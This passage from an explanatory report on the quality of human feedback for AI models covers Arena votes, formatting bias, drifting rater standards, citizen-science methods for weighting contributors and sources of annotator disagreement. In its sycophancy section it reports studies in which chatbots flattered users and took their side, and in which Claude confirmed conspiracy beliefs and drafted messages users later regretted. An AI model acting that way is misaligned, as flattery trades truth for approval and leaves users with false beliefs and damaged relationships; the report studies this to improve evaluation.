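| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no correct answer, and most of the remaining gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. In the GPT-3.5 contests, expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert, so some apparent voter errors are ordinary differences of opinion.

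These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most contests whoever was judging. If a voter and an expert each picked GPT-4-Turbo at random, at the rates shown in the table, they would still agree in 67% to 75% of contests, depending on the expert and the opponent. The actual figures are 73% to 83%, and one of them is no better than chance. This is a rough calculation, and the treatment of ties could change it, but it shows why an audit should include models of similar quality, for which judges would agree less often by chance.

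The win rates are more reassuring. The voters and both experts preferred the same model, though the voters gave it a smaller lead. On Arena's 400-point scale, the voters' win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B corresponds to a lead of about 254 points, and the experts' win rates to leads of about 330 and 370. Random mistakes by voters would produce this pattern, because they shrink the gaps between models but leave their order intact, given enough votes. If GPT-4-Turbo deserved to win 89% of contests and voters picked the wrong answer one time in ten, it would win 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 81%.

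Some voters choose a winner when there is hardly anything to judge. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies were often nearly the same, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% for all prompts. A few may have sincerely preferred the warmer greeting, but Jung and colleagues think many of these choices were arbitrary. Developers can run this check without hiring judges by measuring how often voters pick a winner in cases where an honest voter should usually call a tie.

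### Formatting as bias or as quality

Random mistakes are a smaller problem than a shared taste for something other than substance. The best recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, a site like Arena that the French government runs. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes on answers in French, excluding ties. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the voter could see at that moment and measured its formatting, length and language.

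They then added these measurements to the Bradley–Terry formula, as Arena had done for the left-hand position, so that an answer gets a bonus for each feature it has more of than its rival. Since the formula still gives every model its own score, a feature doesn't get credit just because good models tend to use it. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) more of a feature than its rival.

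| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have headings, lists and bold text, so an estimate for one feature alone includes part of the effect of the others. The estimates for bold text and variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in a moving 50-word window, shrank least. Readability made little difference. Position also made little difference, unlike in the contests that Arena inserted into ordinary chats, and the first answer won 49.9% of votes.

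These effects are small in any single vote. An 11% rise in the odds raises a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%, and a 16.8% rise raises it to 53.9%. The effects add up across a leaderboard because some models format heavily in every answer. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The site's own leaderboard lets readers switch a similar adjustment on and off. In July 2026, it ranked GPT-5.3 47th without the adjustment and first with it.

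Many people would find the adjusted ranking more believable only because they already expect GPT-5.3 to do well. To test the adjusted ranking properly, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven tests of capability that don't use votes. If formatting were just a bias, the adjusted ranking should match those tests better, but adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven. On the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. However, each comparison included only 10 to 38 models, and none of the differences for formatting was statistically clear.

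These results may mean that style sways voters regardless of content. A heading can make a weak argument look organised, and someone who skims may reward the answer that looks more thorough. Bold text mattered less once people had seen more of the models' work, which supports this reading. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% in conversations with one prompt and by only 3.1% in longer ones. But people who continue a conversation may differ from those who vote at once, so this doesn't prove that reading more reduces the bias.

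The other reading is that style is part of a good answer. A list of steps is easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and a longer answer may be longer because it is complete. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies (Schneider et al., 2018), which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from teaching materials. On this view, adjusting for formatting removes information about quality, which would explain why the adjustment brought the ranking no closer to the capability tests. But those tests are weak evidence here, because they mostly check whether a model gets hard problems right, and a model can do that while explaining itself badly.

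Both readings are probably true of some votes, but the proportions can't be determined from the votes alone. An experiment that showed people the same content with and without formatting could measure them. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together. It is harder to avoid choosing between the two in training. Leaving style in the reward model will produce more bold text and longer answers, while taking it out may lose some clarity and completeness.

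### Standards that rise over time

Ratings can also change when the model doesn't. Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it got worse, and sometimes they were right, because companies update models without changing their names. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the users had changed instead. They took 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, such as GPT-4 as released on a particular date, and looked at how the verdicts on each pair changed over the months.

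The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose for all fourteen pairs of models that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters became less willing to accept either model in a pair, but they kept ranking the two in the same order. Over the seven and a half months of 2024 data, the share for "both are bad" rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of wins among voters who picked a winner moved by less than 2 points either way.

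Chen and colleagues tested other explanations for the rise. It remained when they allowed for the language, difficulty and subject of prompts, when they looked only at easy prompts in English, and between changes to Arena's interface. The log for those months includes scrambled network addresses, so they could roughly follow voters over time, although people can share or change an address. Individual voters became harsher by 1.9 points a month. Later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones, which suggests that they had already got used to better models elsewhere.

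The data don't show whether voters raised their standards or read more closely. A voter who has learned to spot invented references will reject more answers, even if their standards haven't changed. The data also end in August 2024 and come from people who enjoy comparing models, so the same rate may not apply to an office assistant today.

If the effect does carry over, it makes ratings unreliable for some common uses. Judging one answer on its own, as a thumbs rating does, requires a standard, which changes over time. A company could see approval of an unchanged model fall each month and conclude that something had broken, or keep improving its model and see no progress. The latter happened on Arena as a whole, where a typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the beginning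 and 20.6% at the end.

The same drift in users' standards affects training data. If a developer pools thumbs ratings from two years, a response that users accepted in the first year may be as good as one they rejected in the second. The reward model then gets contradictory labels for equally good responses, and it may learn to favour whatever was typical of the earlier ones. Pairwise votes are less affected, because the voter compares two answers at the same moment and any rise in standards applies to both.

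Chen and colleagues show how to correct ratings of single answers for changes in how harshly users rate. The developer keeps serving an old, unchanged model to a small share of users and subtracts the change in its ratings from the change in the current model's ratings. Suppose that over six months dislikes of the old model rise from 10% to 14% and dislikes of the current one rise from 10% to 12%. Users have become harsher by 4 points, so the current model has improved by about 2 points even though its ratings got worse. When the researchers corrected for drift, estimating it for each model from contests between other models, the average rise in "both are bad" votes was 0.19 points a month, down from 1.40 before the correction.

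Whether to make this correction depends on how the ratings will be used. If people now need more from an assistant than they did in 2023, a harsher rating of an old answer is accurate because the answer no longer satisfies them. A developer who wants to know whether the model itself has changed needs the corrected figure.

### Answers that people like but that do not serve them

Ratings diverge from quality most seriously when people ask for advice about their own lives. Models often show sycophancy, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how sycophancy affects people and how they rate it.

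In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and were chosen because forum users had said yes. Each participant read a reply that either supported what the person had done or agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a chatbot set up to take their side about as often as leading commercial models did.

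Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to come back to it. But after the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the supportive one.

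In the second experiment, participants rated the same replies lower when they believed an AI had written them than when they believed a person had, but the flattery influenced them just as much in both cases. Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". A question about fairness on a feedback form might therefore not detect sycophancy, because people tend to find a verdict fair when they agree with it.

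The experiments have limits. Every reply either supported or criticised the user, so part of the difference in ratings may come from dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. The researchers had no neutral condition because participants tended to take "neutral" replies as support. In the live chats nobody could check who had been at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes are stronger on this point because outsiders had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The study also measured people's intentions straight afterwards, not whether they later made up. Still, because participants were randomly assigned to the two kinds of reply, the study shows that sycophancy itself raised the ratings, which no analysis of existing votes can show.

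Evidence from real conversations supports this. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential. An AI model graded the conversations on a four-step scale, and its grades were within one step of human grades more than 95% of the time.

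In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort the user's view of reality, made up 0.076%. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software. In the worst examples, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the targets of conspiracies, or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

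Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up at a higher rate than average, for all three kinds. Anthropic has no commercial reason to publish such a result about its own product, which makes the result more credible. But it doesn't show that users liked these answers because they were disempowering. The comparison covers only people who chose to leave a rating, and someone who has just discussed a personal problem may be more likely to click thumbs-up than someone fixing a spreadsheet. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people want to defer to an adviser, and a conversation with the potential for harm may not have caused any.

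In a small number of cases, the harm was visible in the conversation. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they immediately regretted it because the words weren't their own. Others acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, for instance by ending relationships, and most of them continued to hold those beliefs. Asking users again a week later would catch the regretted messages but would probably miss the false beliefs, which only someone outside the conversation could recognise.

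## Estimating contributors' accuracy with citizen-science methods

A relabelling audit measures users' average accuracy, but some users are far more accurate than others. A developer who could tell them apart could rely more on the accurate ones. Citizen-science projects, in which members of the public count birds, measure rainfall or sort photographs of galaxies, have dealt with this problem for decades. Many let anyone join. The successful ones cope with inaccurate volunteers by finding out how often volunteers make mistakes and combining several people's answers so that most of the mistakes cancel out.

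### How volunteer projects check their data

*Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) reviews how ecological and environmental projects check the quality of volunteers' data. The projects compare volunteers with professionals, who also make mistakes. For example, experienced observers flying over Alaska spotted only 68% of the moose known to be there. Volunteers typically identify species correctly 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the task. In one project, they correctly identified 82% of the easy plant species and 65% of the hard ones.

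Some projects train their volunteers. The Monarch Larva Monitoring Project, which counts butterfly larvae, runs workshops that last 4 to 11 hours. Few website visitors would sit through training that long, so online projects tend to offer a short tutorial or teach people as they work. The bird-recording site eBird, for example, shows each volunteer a list of the birds most common at that place and time.

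A project can check whether the teaching worked by mixing in gold items, which are test items with known answers. Stardust@home, whose volunteers look for interstellar dust grains in images, does this and tells volunteers their success rate so they can improve. Planet Hunters, whose volunteers search for planets around other stars, inserts artificial examples.

Projects on Zooniverse show each image to several people and combine their answers. When repeating every observation would cost too much, a project can repeat only some of them. In Mountain Watch, hikers record when alpine plants flower, and some of their reports come from fixed plots that trained staff also visit. The project can compare the hikers' reports from those plots with the staff's and use the differences to adjust the hikers' other reports.

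Experts can't check everything either, so they concentrate on the doubtful cases. Project FeederWatch automatically flags reports of unlikely birds or very large flocks, and regional experts then ask for a photograph. Over three years, only 1.3% of reports needed this review. But such a filter catches only implausible mistakes. If someone mistakes a rare finch for a common one, the report looks normal, so nobody checks it.

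### What a majority vote can achieve

Suppose that five contributors judge the same item, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Five mediocre contributors therefore give a correct majority 83.7% of the time, and 25 do so about 98% of the time. But more votes help only when contributors are right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a trick question, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

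Snapshot Serengeti shows how well this works in practice. The project placed automatic cameras in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania and asked the public to identify the animals in the photographs. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 28,000 volunteers classified 1.51 million images. The volunteers saw a simple tutorial but took no test. They chose from 48 species and groups, either directly from a list or with filters such as horn shape and coat pattern, or clicked "nothing here" if they saw no animals.

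The project retired an image, or stopped collecting answers for it, once the answers were clear enough. It did so if the first five answers were all "nothing here", if ten answers in total were "nothing here", or if ten answers identified the same animal. Otherwise, it collected answers until the image had 25 identifications. Volunteers classified images faster than the cameras produced them, so the project showed many images again, and those with animals ended up with a median of 27 answers. The project used the most common answer for each image.

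Experts checked a random sample of 3,829 images. The untrained volunteers did about as well as a single expert. Their combined answer matched the experts' on 97.9% of the images, while a single expert matched the consensus of experts on 96.6%. The comparison slightly favors the volunteers, because nobody rechecked apparently easy images that an expert and the volunteers had both got wrong. Two of the researchers made a final ruling only where an expert disagreed with the volunteers or found the image especially hard.

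Swanson and colleagues then worked out how many volunteers the project had needed. They drew random subsets of the answers to each image and found that combined accuracy was about 90% with 5 volunteers, 95% with 10 and 98% with 20. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right 97% of the time, not 90%. Accuracy was lower because some photographs, such as a blurred antelope at dusk, are hard for everyone. Anyone who assumes independent mistakes when deciding how many ratings to collect will therefore collect too few.

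### Rare cases and disagreement as a warning

Accuracy averaged 97.9% but varied widely between species. Every giraffe and hippopotamus in the expert sample was labelled correctly, but only 70% of jackal labels and 50% of aardwolf labels were correct. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, which are extremely rare, accuracy remained low even with 30 volunteers. Swanson and colleagues suggest that volunteers get little practice with rare animals and are eager to report them. Similarly, chatbot users might judge everyday answers well but misjudge answers to unusual medical questions, where mistakes matter most.

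Disagreement among volunteers turned out to be a good guide to which images needed a second look. Swanson and colleagues measured it with an evenness score:

evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln S

Here S is the number of species that volunteers named, and each p is the share of votes for one of them. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes split equally. If 24 volunteers say zebra and one says wildebeest, the score is 0.24. If 7 say wildebeest, 5 say buffalo and 3 say topi, the score is 0.95.

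When evenness was below 0.5, the winning answer was correct 99.8% of the time. Above 0.5 it was correct 85% of the time, and above 0.75 only 71%. A project can send the images with high evenness to experts and accept the rest. To study a rare species, Swanson and colleagues would also check doubtful images of similar-looking animals, in case some show the rare one.

The site had no "I don't know" button because people overused it in an early trial. Volunteers therefore had to guess. Their guesses often contained information, but every photograph that nobody could identify received a wrong answer. These photographs were only 0.8% of the sample but accounted for more than a third of the errors. Volunteers tended to choose "nothing here" for them, so when a photograph did contain an animal, a high share of "nothing here" answers was the best sign that it couldn't be identified.

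### Giving better contributors more weight

In Snapshot Serengeti, newcomers averaged 78.5% accuracy, while most people who had classified hundreds of images exceeded 90%. Counting everyone's votes equally ignores this difference. If contributors make independent mistakes on a question with two equally likely answers, the best weight for a contributor who is right with probability p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

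A contributor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.405, so five such contributors together get 2.03. The good contributor slightly outweighs the five weak ones, and when all five disagree with her, she is right 54% of the time. A contributor who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, because the opposite of what they say is usually true.

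To use these weights, a project needs to know how accurate each person is. It can measure this with gold items or by agreement with other contributors, which requires no known answers. Galaxy Zoo, which asks volunteers to sort galaxies by shape, has used agreement in several rounds. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008) describe the first round in *Galaxy Zoo*. It began in July 2007 and covered 893,212 objects from a telescope survey. Volunteers mainly distinguished spiral galaxies from elliptical ones, which look like smooth balls of light. They could start after correctly classifying more than 11 of 15 test galaxies. Over 100,000 people took part, and each galaxy received about 38 classifications.

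The researchers began by counting every vote equally. They then gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the result, recalculated the result with those weights, and repeated this until the weights settled. Hardly any verdicts changed, but more galaxies passed the project's strict test of 80% agreement, including about 15% more ellipticals. This doesn't prove the verdicts became more accurate because, as Lintott and colleagues warned, such weights favour the majority's opinion, which can be wrong.

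The second round asked for finer details, such as the number of spiral arms. Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, report more than 16 million classifications of 304,122 galaxies by 83,943 people, with a median of 44 per galaxy in the main sample. They gave each volunteer a consistency score. Suppose that 70% of people choose answer a, 20% choose b and 10% choose c. Someone who votes for a gets a score of (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8, because 70% of people also chose a, 80% also rejected b and 90% also rejected c. Someone who votes for c gets (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4. Averaging over all of a volunteer's votes gives the consistency k, and the weight is

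w = min(1, (k/0.6)^8.5)

About 95% of volunteers had a consistency of 0.6 or more, which gave them full weight. The weight falls to 0.21 at a consistency of 0.5 and to 0.03 at 0.4. The maximum weight is 1, so the formula removes the least consistent volunteers but, unlike log-odds weights, doesn't give extra influence to the best ones.

In Galaxy Zoo, weighting volunteers' classifications has made little difference overall. It helped more in Snapshot Serengeti, where Kosmala and colleagues cite an analysis in which weighting raised accuracy from 96.4% to 98.6%, removing more than half of the errors. This may be because most people can recognise a spiral galaxy, but only some volunteers know enough to tell dozens of species apart.

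In a recent round of Galaxy Zoo, a better form made weighting unnecessary. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Galaxy Zoo* that weighting had mainly excluded a few people who kept answering "star or artifact", which took them straight to the next picture. In the new round, that answer led to another question. The behaviour disappeared, and only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers would have lost any weight, so the researchers dropped the weights. Chatbot developers should check for similar shortcuts. For example, if a thumbs-down opens a form and a thumbs-up doesn't, people in a hurry have a reason to avoid the thumbs-down.

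### The Dawid–Skene method

A single weight treats all of a person's mistakes alike. A lenient contributor might call 95% of correct answers correct, but also 60% of incorrect ones. Praise from this person raises the odds that an answer is correct by a factor of only 1.6 (0.95/0.60), while a complaint raises the odds that it is incorrect by a factor of 8 (0.40/0.05). A confusion matrix records each kind of mistake separately, in a table of how often a contributor gives each label to items of each true kind.

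Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these tables without knowing any true answers. They had medical records in mind, where errors occur and a patient's true response may be unknown.

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Count how common each label is and how often each contributor gave each label to items of each kind. These counts provide the confusion matrices.
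3. Calculate new probabilities for every item. For each possible label, multiply its overall frequency by the probability, according to the matrices, of the answers that contributors actually gave. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that an item with a 64% chance of being correct counts as 0.64 of a correct item. Stop when the figures settle.

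In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla each judge whether 200 chatbot answers are factually correct. All three agree on 94 answers. Ana alone disagrees on 22, Ben alone on 42 and Carla alone on 42. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that in each of these four groups the majority says "correct" half the time and "incorrect" half the time. Each contributor's two error rates are then equal, so one accuracy figure describes their whole matrix.

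The majority calls 100 answers correct. Ana agrees on 89 of them, and Ben and Carla on 79 each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 89%, 79% and 79%. Now take an answer that Ana calls incorrect and the other two call correct. If it is correct, the probability of those three votes is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. If it is incorrect, the probability is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039. Ana is therefore right with probability 0.039/(0.039 + 0.069), or 36%, whereas the majority vote had given her no chance at all. Repeating the steps gives these figures:

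| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Carla's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when both disagree with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

At the end, the method overrules the majority on all 22 answers where Ana stood alone, because Ben and Carla contradict each other so often. They disagree on 84 of the 200 answers, or 42%, while two people who were each right 79% of the time would disagree on only about 33%. Their accuracy must be lower than it first seemed, and Ana, who disagrees with each of them less often, must be better. The final figures take many rounds to reach, and Dawid and Skene called the procedure slow but sure.

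The method assumes that every item has a single true label. Among items with the same true label, it assumes that contributors make mistakes independently of one another and that each contributor is equally accurate on easy and hard items. The Serengeti photographs contradict the last assumption. If most contributors were worse than chance, the method could produce labels that are the opposite of the true ones.

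The independence assumption is the most dangerous to get wrong. Suppose Ben and Carla are one person with two accounts. They always agree, so they always form the majority, and the first round gives each an estimated accuracy of 100%. Ana's votes then have no effect, however accurate she is, and repeating the steps doesn't change this.

### Errors that everyone shares

People can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Suppose one chatbot answer in ten contains a falsehood convincing enough to fool everybody, and each contributor judges the other nine correctly 70% of the time. A majority vote of five contributors is then right on about 75% of answers (0.9 × 83.7%). Adding more voters raises this towards 90%, but never above it.

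Disagreement also can't reveal errors that all the voters share. In this example, all five voters agree on about 25% of answers. Those include the 10% that fool everyone, so roughly 40% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. Weighting voters by agreement makes the problem worse, because anyone who spots the falsehood appears to be a poor contributor.

Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers whether the arms of each spiral galaxy wound clockwise or anticlockwise. The two directions should be equally common, but among galaxies with at least 80% agreement, volunteers classified 18,471 as anticlockwise and 17,100 as clockwise. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large in so many galaxies. Taken at face value, the votes implied that the universe has a preferred direction of spin.

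Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, tested whether the anticlockwise excess was real by adding mirror images of some galaxies to the site. A real excess should have appeared as a clockwise one in the mirrored pictures. In a roughly random sample, volunteers found 923 anticlockwise and 839 clockwise galaxies in unmirrored black-and-white pictures. In the mirrored pictures they still found more anticlockwise ones, 905 against 864. When the researchers kept only galaxies that passed the 80% test in both the original and mirrored pictures, 739 were anticlockwise and 739 were clockwise.

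Clockwise galaxies probably had a slightly smaller chance of reaching 80% agreement. The volunteers probably hadn't mistaken clear clockwise galaxies for anticlockwise ones, since dozens of people would have had to press the same wrong button. Land and colleagues couldn't tell whether human vision or the design of the site was responsible. The volunteers as a whole shared the tendency, so excluding a few bad ones would not have removed it. The mirror test revealed it without anyone knowing the true direction of any galaxy.

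Volunteers shared a larger error on faint galaxies. A distant spiral looks so small and dim that its arms disappear, and people classify it as elliptical. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010) point out in *Galaxy Zoo 1* that volunteers may agree strongly about such a galaxy and still be wrong. They attribute the error to the images rather than the volunteers, because an expert would have the same problem.

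The project corrected for this by using nearby galaxies, whose arms are visible, as a standard. It grouped galaxies by true size and brightness and assumed each group contains the same mix of shapes at every distance. Suppose volunteers see one elliptical for every spiral among the nearby members of a group, but three for every spiral among the distant ones. The odds of "elliptical" for the distant galaxies are three times too high. If a distant galaxy gets 60% of its votes for elliptical and 40% for spiral, its odds are 1.5. Dividing by 3 gives 0.5, so the corrected probability that it is elliptical is about 33%.

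In some groups, which held about 6% of all galaxies, the correction changed the majority's verdict on more than half of the members. The correction is more trustworthy for a group than for any one galaxy, because it cannot show which of the blurs are really spirals. It also depends on the assumption about the mix of shapes. Pearson and colleagues did not make this correction in their later round. That round included galaxies so distant, and therefore seen so far in the past, that those of the same size and brightness may really have had different shapes. They also lacked distance estimates for a fifth of the objects.

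Whether to correct the votes depends on what they are for. *Galaxy Zoo (2019)* describes a computer model that predicts volunteers' answers. The researchers trained it on the uncorrected votes because they wanted to predict what people would say about an image, and people can only respond to what they see. A reward model trained on raw public feedback likewise learns the mistakes that all users make.

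### What carries over to chat feedback

Galaxy Zoo 2 had about 44 judgements of each galaxy, and volunteers could not choose which galaxies they saw. Most chat responses get at most one rating, so they lack the overlapping ratings that majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method require.

Users are also harder to compare when items aren't randomly assigned. Suppose one user asks only for birthday messages and another only for tax advice. If the first clicks thumbs-up more often, it may be because the birthday messages were better, because the user is more lenient, or because mistakes in a birthday message are harder to see. The ratings alone aren't enough to separate these explanations. On Zooniverse, volunteers who see random items from the same pool face about the same average difficulty, so a difference between them is evidence about the volunteers themselves.

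Many chat responses, unlike galaxies, have no single right label. Two people can reasonably prefer different wedding toasts, but the Dawid–Skene method would count the less popular preference as a mistake. Developers should apply it only to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a response states a fact correctly or follows an explicit instruction.

Even then, these methods require a record of who gave each rating. The Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues studied don't include one, so nobody can use them to estimate an individual's accuracy.

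The simplest remedy is to collect repeat judgements on a sample. A developer could take a few thousand responses with the original users' permission, remove private details, and ask five or more other users to judge each one. The requests should make sense to outsiders. This resembles the relabelling audit, except that the judges are members of the public, so the developer can also measure how much users differ in accuracy.

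Such a sample can correct the totals even when it can't correct individual ratings. Suppose users in the sample approve of 90% of factually correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and 75% of all ratings are approvals. If c is the share of answers that are correct, then 0.9c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.75, and c is 70%. As with the faint galaxies, this shows how many answers are wrong but not which ones. The method works only if the sample resembles the rest of the ratings and there is a reliable way to check which sampled answers are correct.

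A developer can collect more repeat judgements for some responses than for others. In the recent round of Galaxy Zoo, a program called Zoobot predicted how volunteers would vote and retired images that it predicted with high confidence most people would find featureless. Once the program was in use, images needed 14 classifications on average instead of 40. A developer could likewise use a reward model to identify responses with uncertain scores and send them to more people. But then no one would check the responses that the model scored confidently but wrongly, so some of the repeats should go to responses chosen at random.

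Gold items work for chatbots when somebody can check the answer, for example by running the code, redoing the sum or comparing a summary with its source. A developer might show willing users two answers to such a question, one with a planted error, and record who notices. It shouldn't slip false answers into ordinary chats, where people might act on them. Users may also behave differently if they recognise the test. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers became more cautious while the mirrored and black-and-white images were on the site, and cast about 3% fewer votes for spirals. Skill on gold items also doesn't necessarily extend to other judgements, since a user who spots bugs well may be no better than anyone else at judging advice about a quarrel.

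The mirror test also works well for feedback on AI responses because it doesn't require known correct answers. A developer can show the same two responses to different users with left and right swapped. If users favor the same side regardless of which response is there, their verdicts depend on position rather than content. Moving the bold text and headings from one response to the other tests for formatting bias in the same way.

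To learn anything about individuals, a developer has to store ratings under a stable identifier for each user. Kosmala and colleagues advise projects to keep such identifiers, anonymised if necessary. Volunteers who don't log in are a problem even for Galaxy Zoo, where they supplied 26% of the classifications in the recent round. *Galaxy Zoo (2016)*, a catalogue based on Hubble Space Telescope images, gave all of these volunteers' classifications full weight, citing evidence from a sister project that anonymous volunteers were about as consistent as registered ones. A chatbot company would have to check whether the same is true of its own users.

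Accuracy records help only with people who give enough feedback. If a user is right 80% of the time, their score on a test of 10 gold items will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, and on a test of 100 items by about 4. Most people rate far too few items to reach 100. A developer can estimate separate weights for its few heavy contributors. For everyone else, it is safer to start from the average accuracy of similar users and adjust it only as evidence accumulates.

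## Telling real disagreement from error

The Dawid–Skene method doesn't help with questions that have no single true answer. Two careful people can rate the same response differently, and each may repeat their rating a week later. A developer who treats one of those ratings as an error will train a model that suits only the other person. But some ratings are misclicks, and treating them as real opinions adds noise to the training data.

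### Why sincere people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of annotators' judgements of responses, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight, which was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

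The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes. Some pairs had several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example of a request | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
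| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | How to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model can do the task | A garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A game about overthrowing the government | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | A loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
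| Errors and broken output | An algorithm from number theory | 14% | 24% |

When asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request. One answer to the necklace question was 356 words long and the other was 53, and which is better is a matter of taste. Disagreements about pet discipline come from different values. People's knowledge also affects their ratings. A beginner and a physicist want different explanations of Schrödinger's cat, and only someone who knows number theory will notice a faulty algorithm, so a person who misses the fault is sincere but wrong. Some people misread a response or click the wrong button, so their rating doesn't reflect what they think.

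Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement. They may have undercounted mistakes, because they inferred the causes from the texts rather than asking the annotators. An annotator who picked the shorter answer in a hurry would look like one who prefers short answers. The samples were also small, so each percentage could be off by about 10 points.

In public feedback, users know what they meant by their own requests, so ambiguous wording doesn't confuse their ratings. But two users may type the same words and want different things, so a reward model given only the words gets contradictory labels.

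### The case for keeping disagreement and the case for one label

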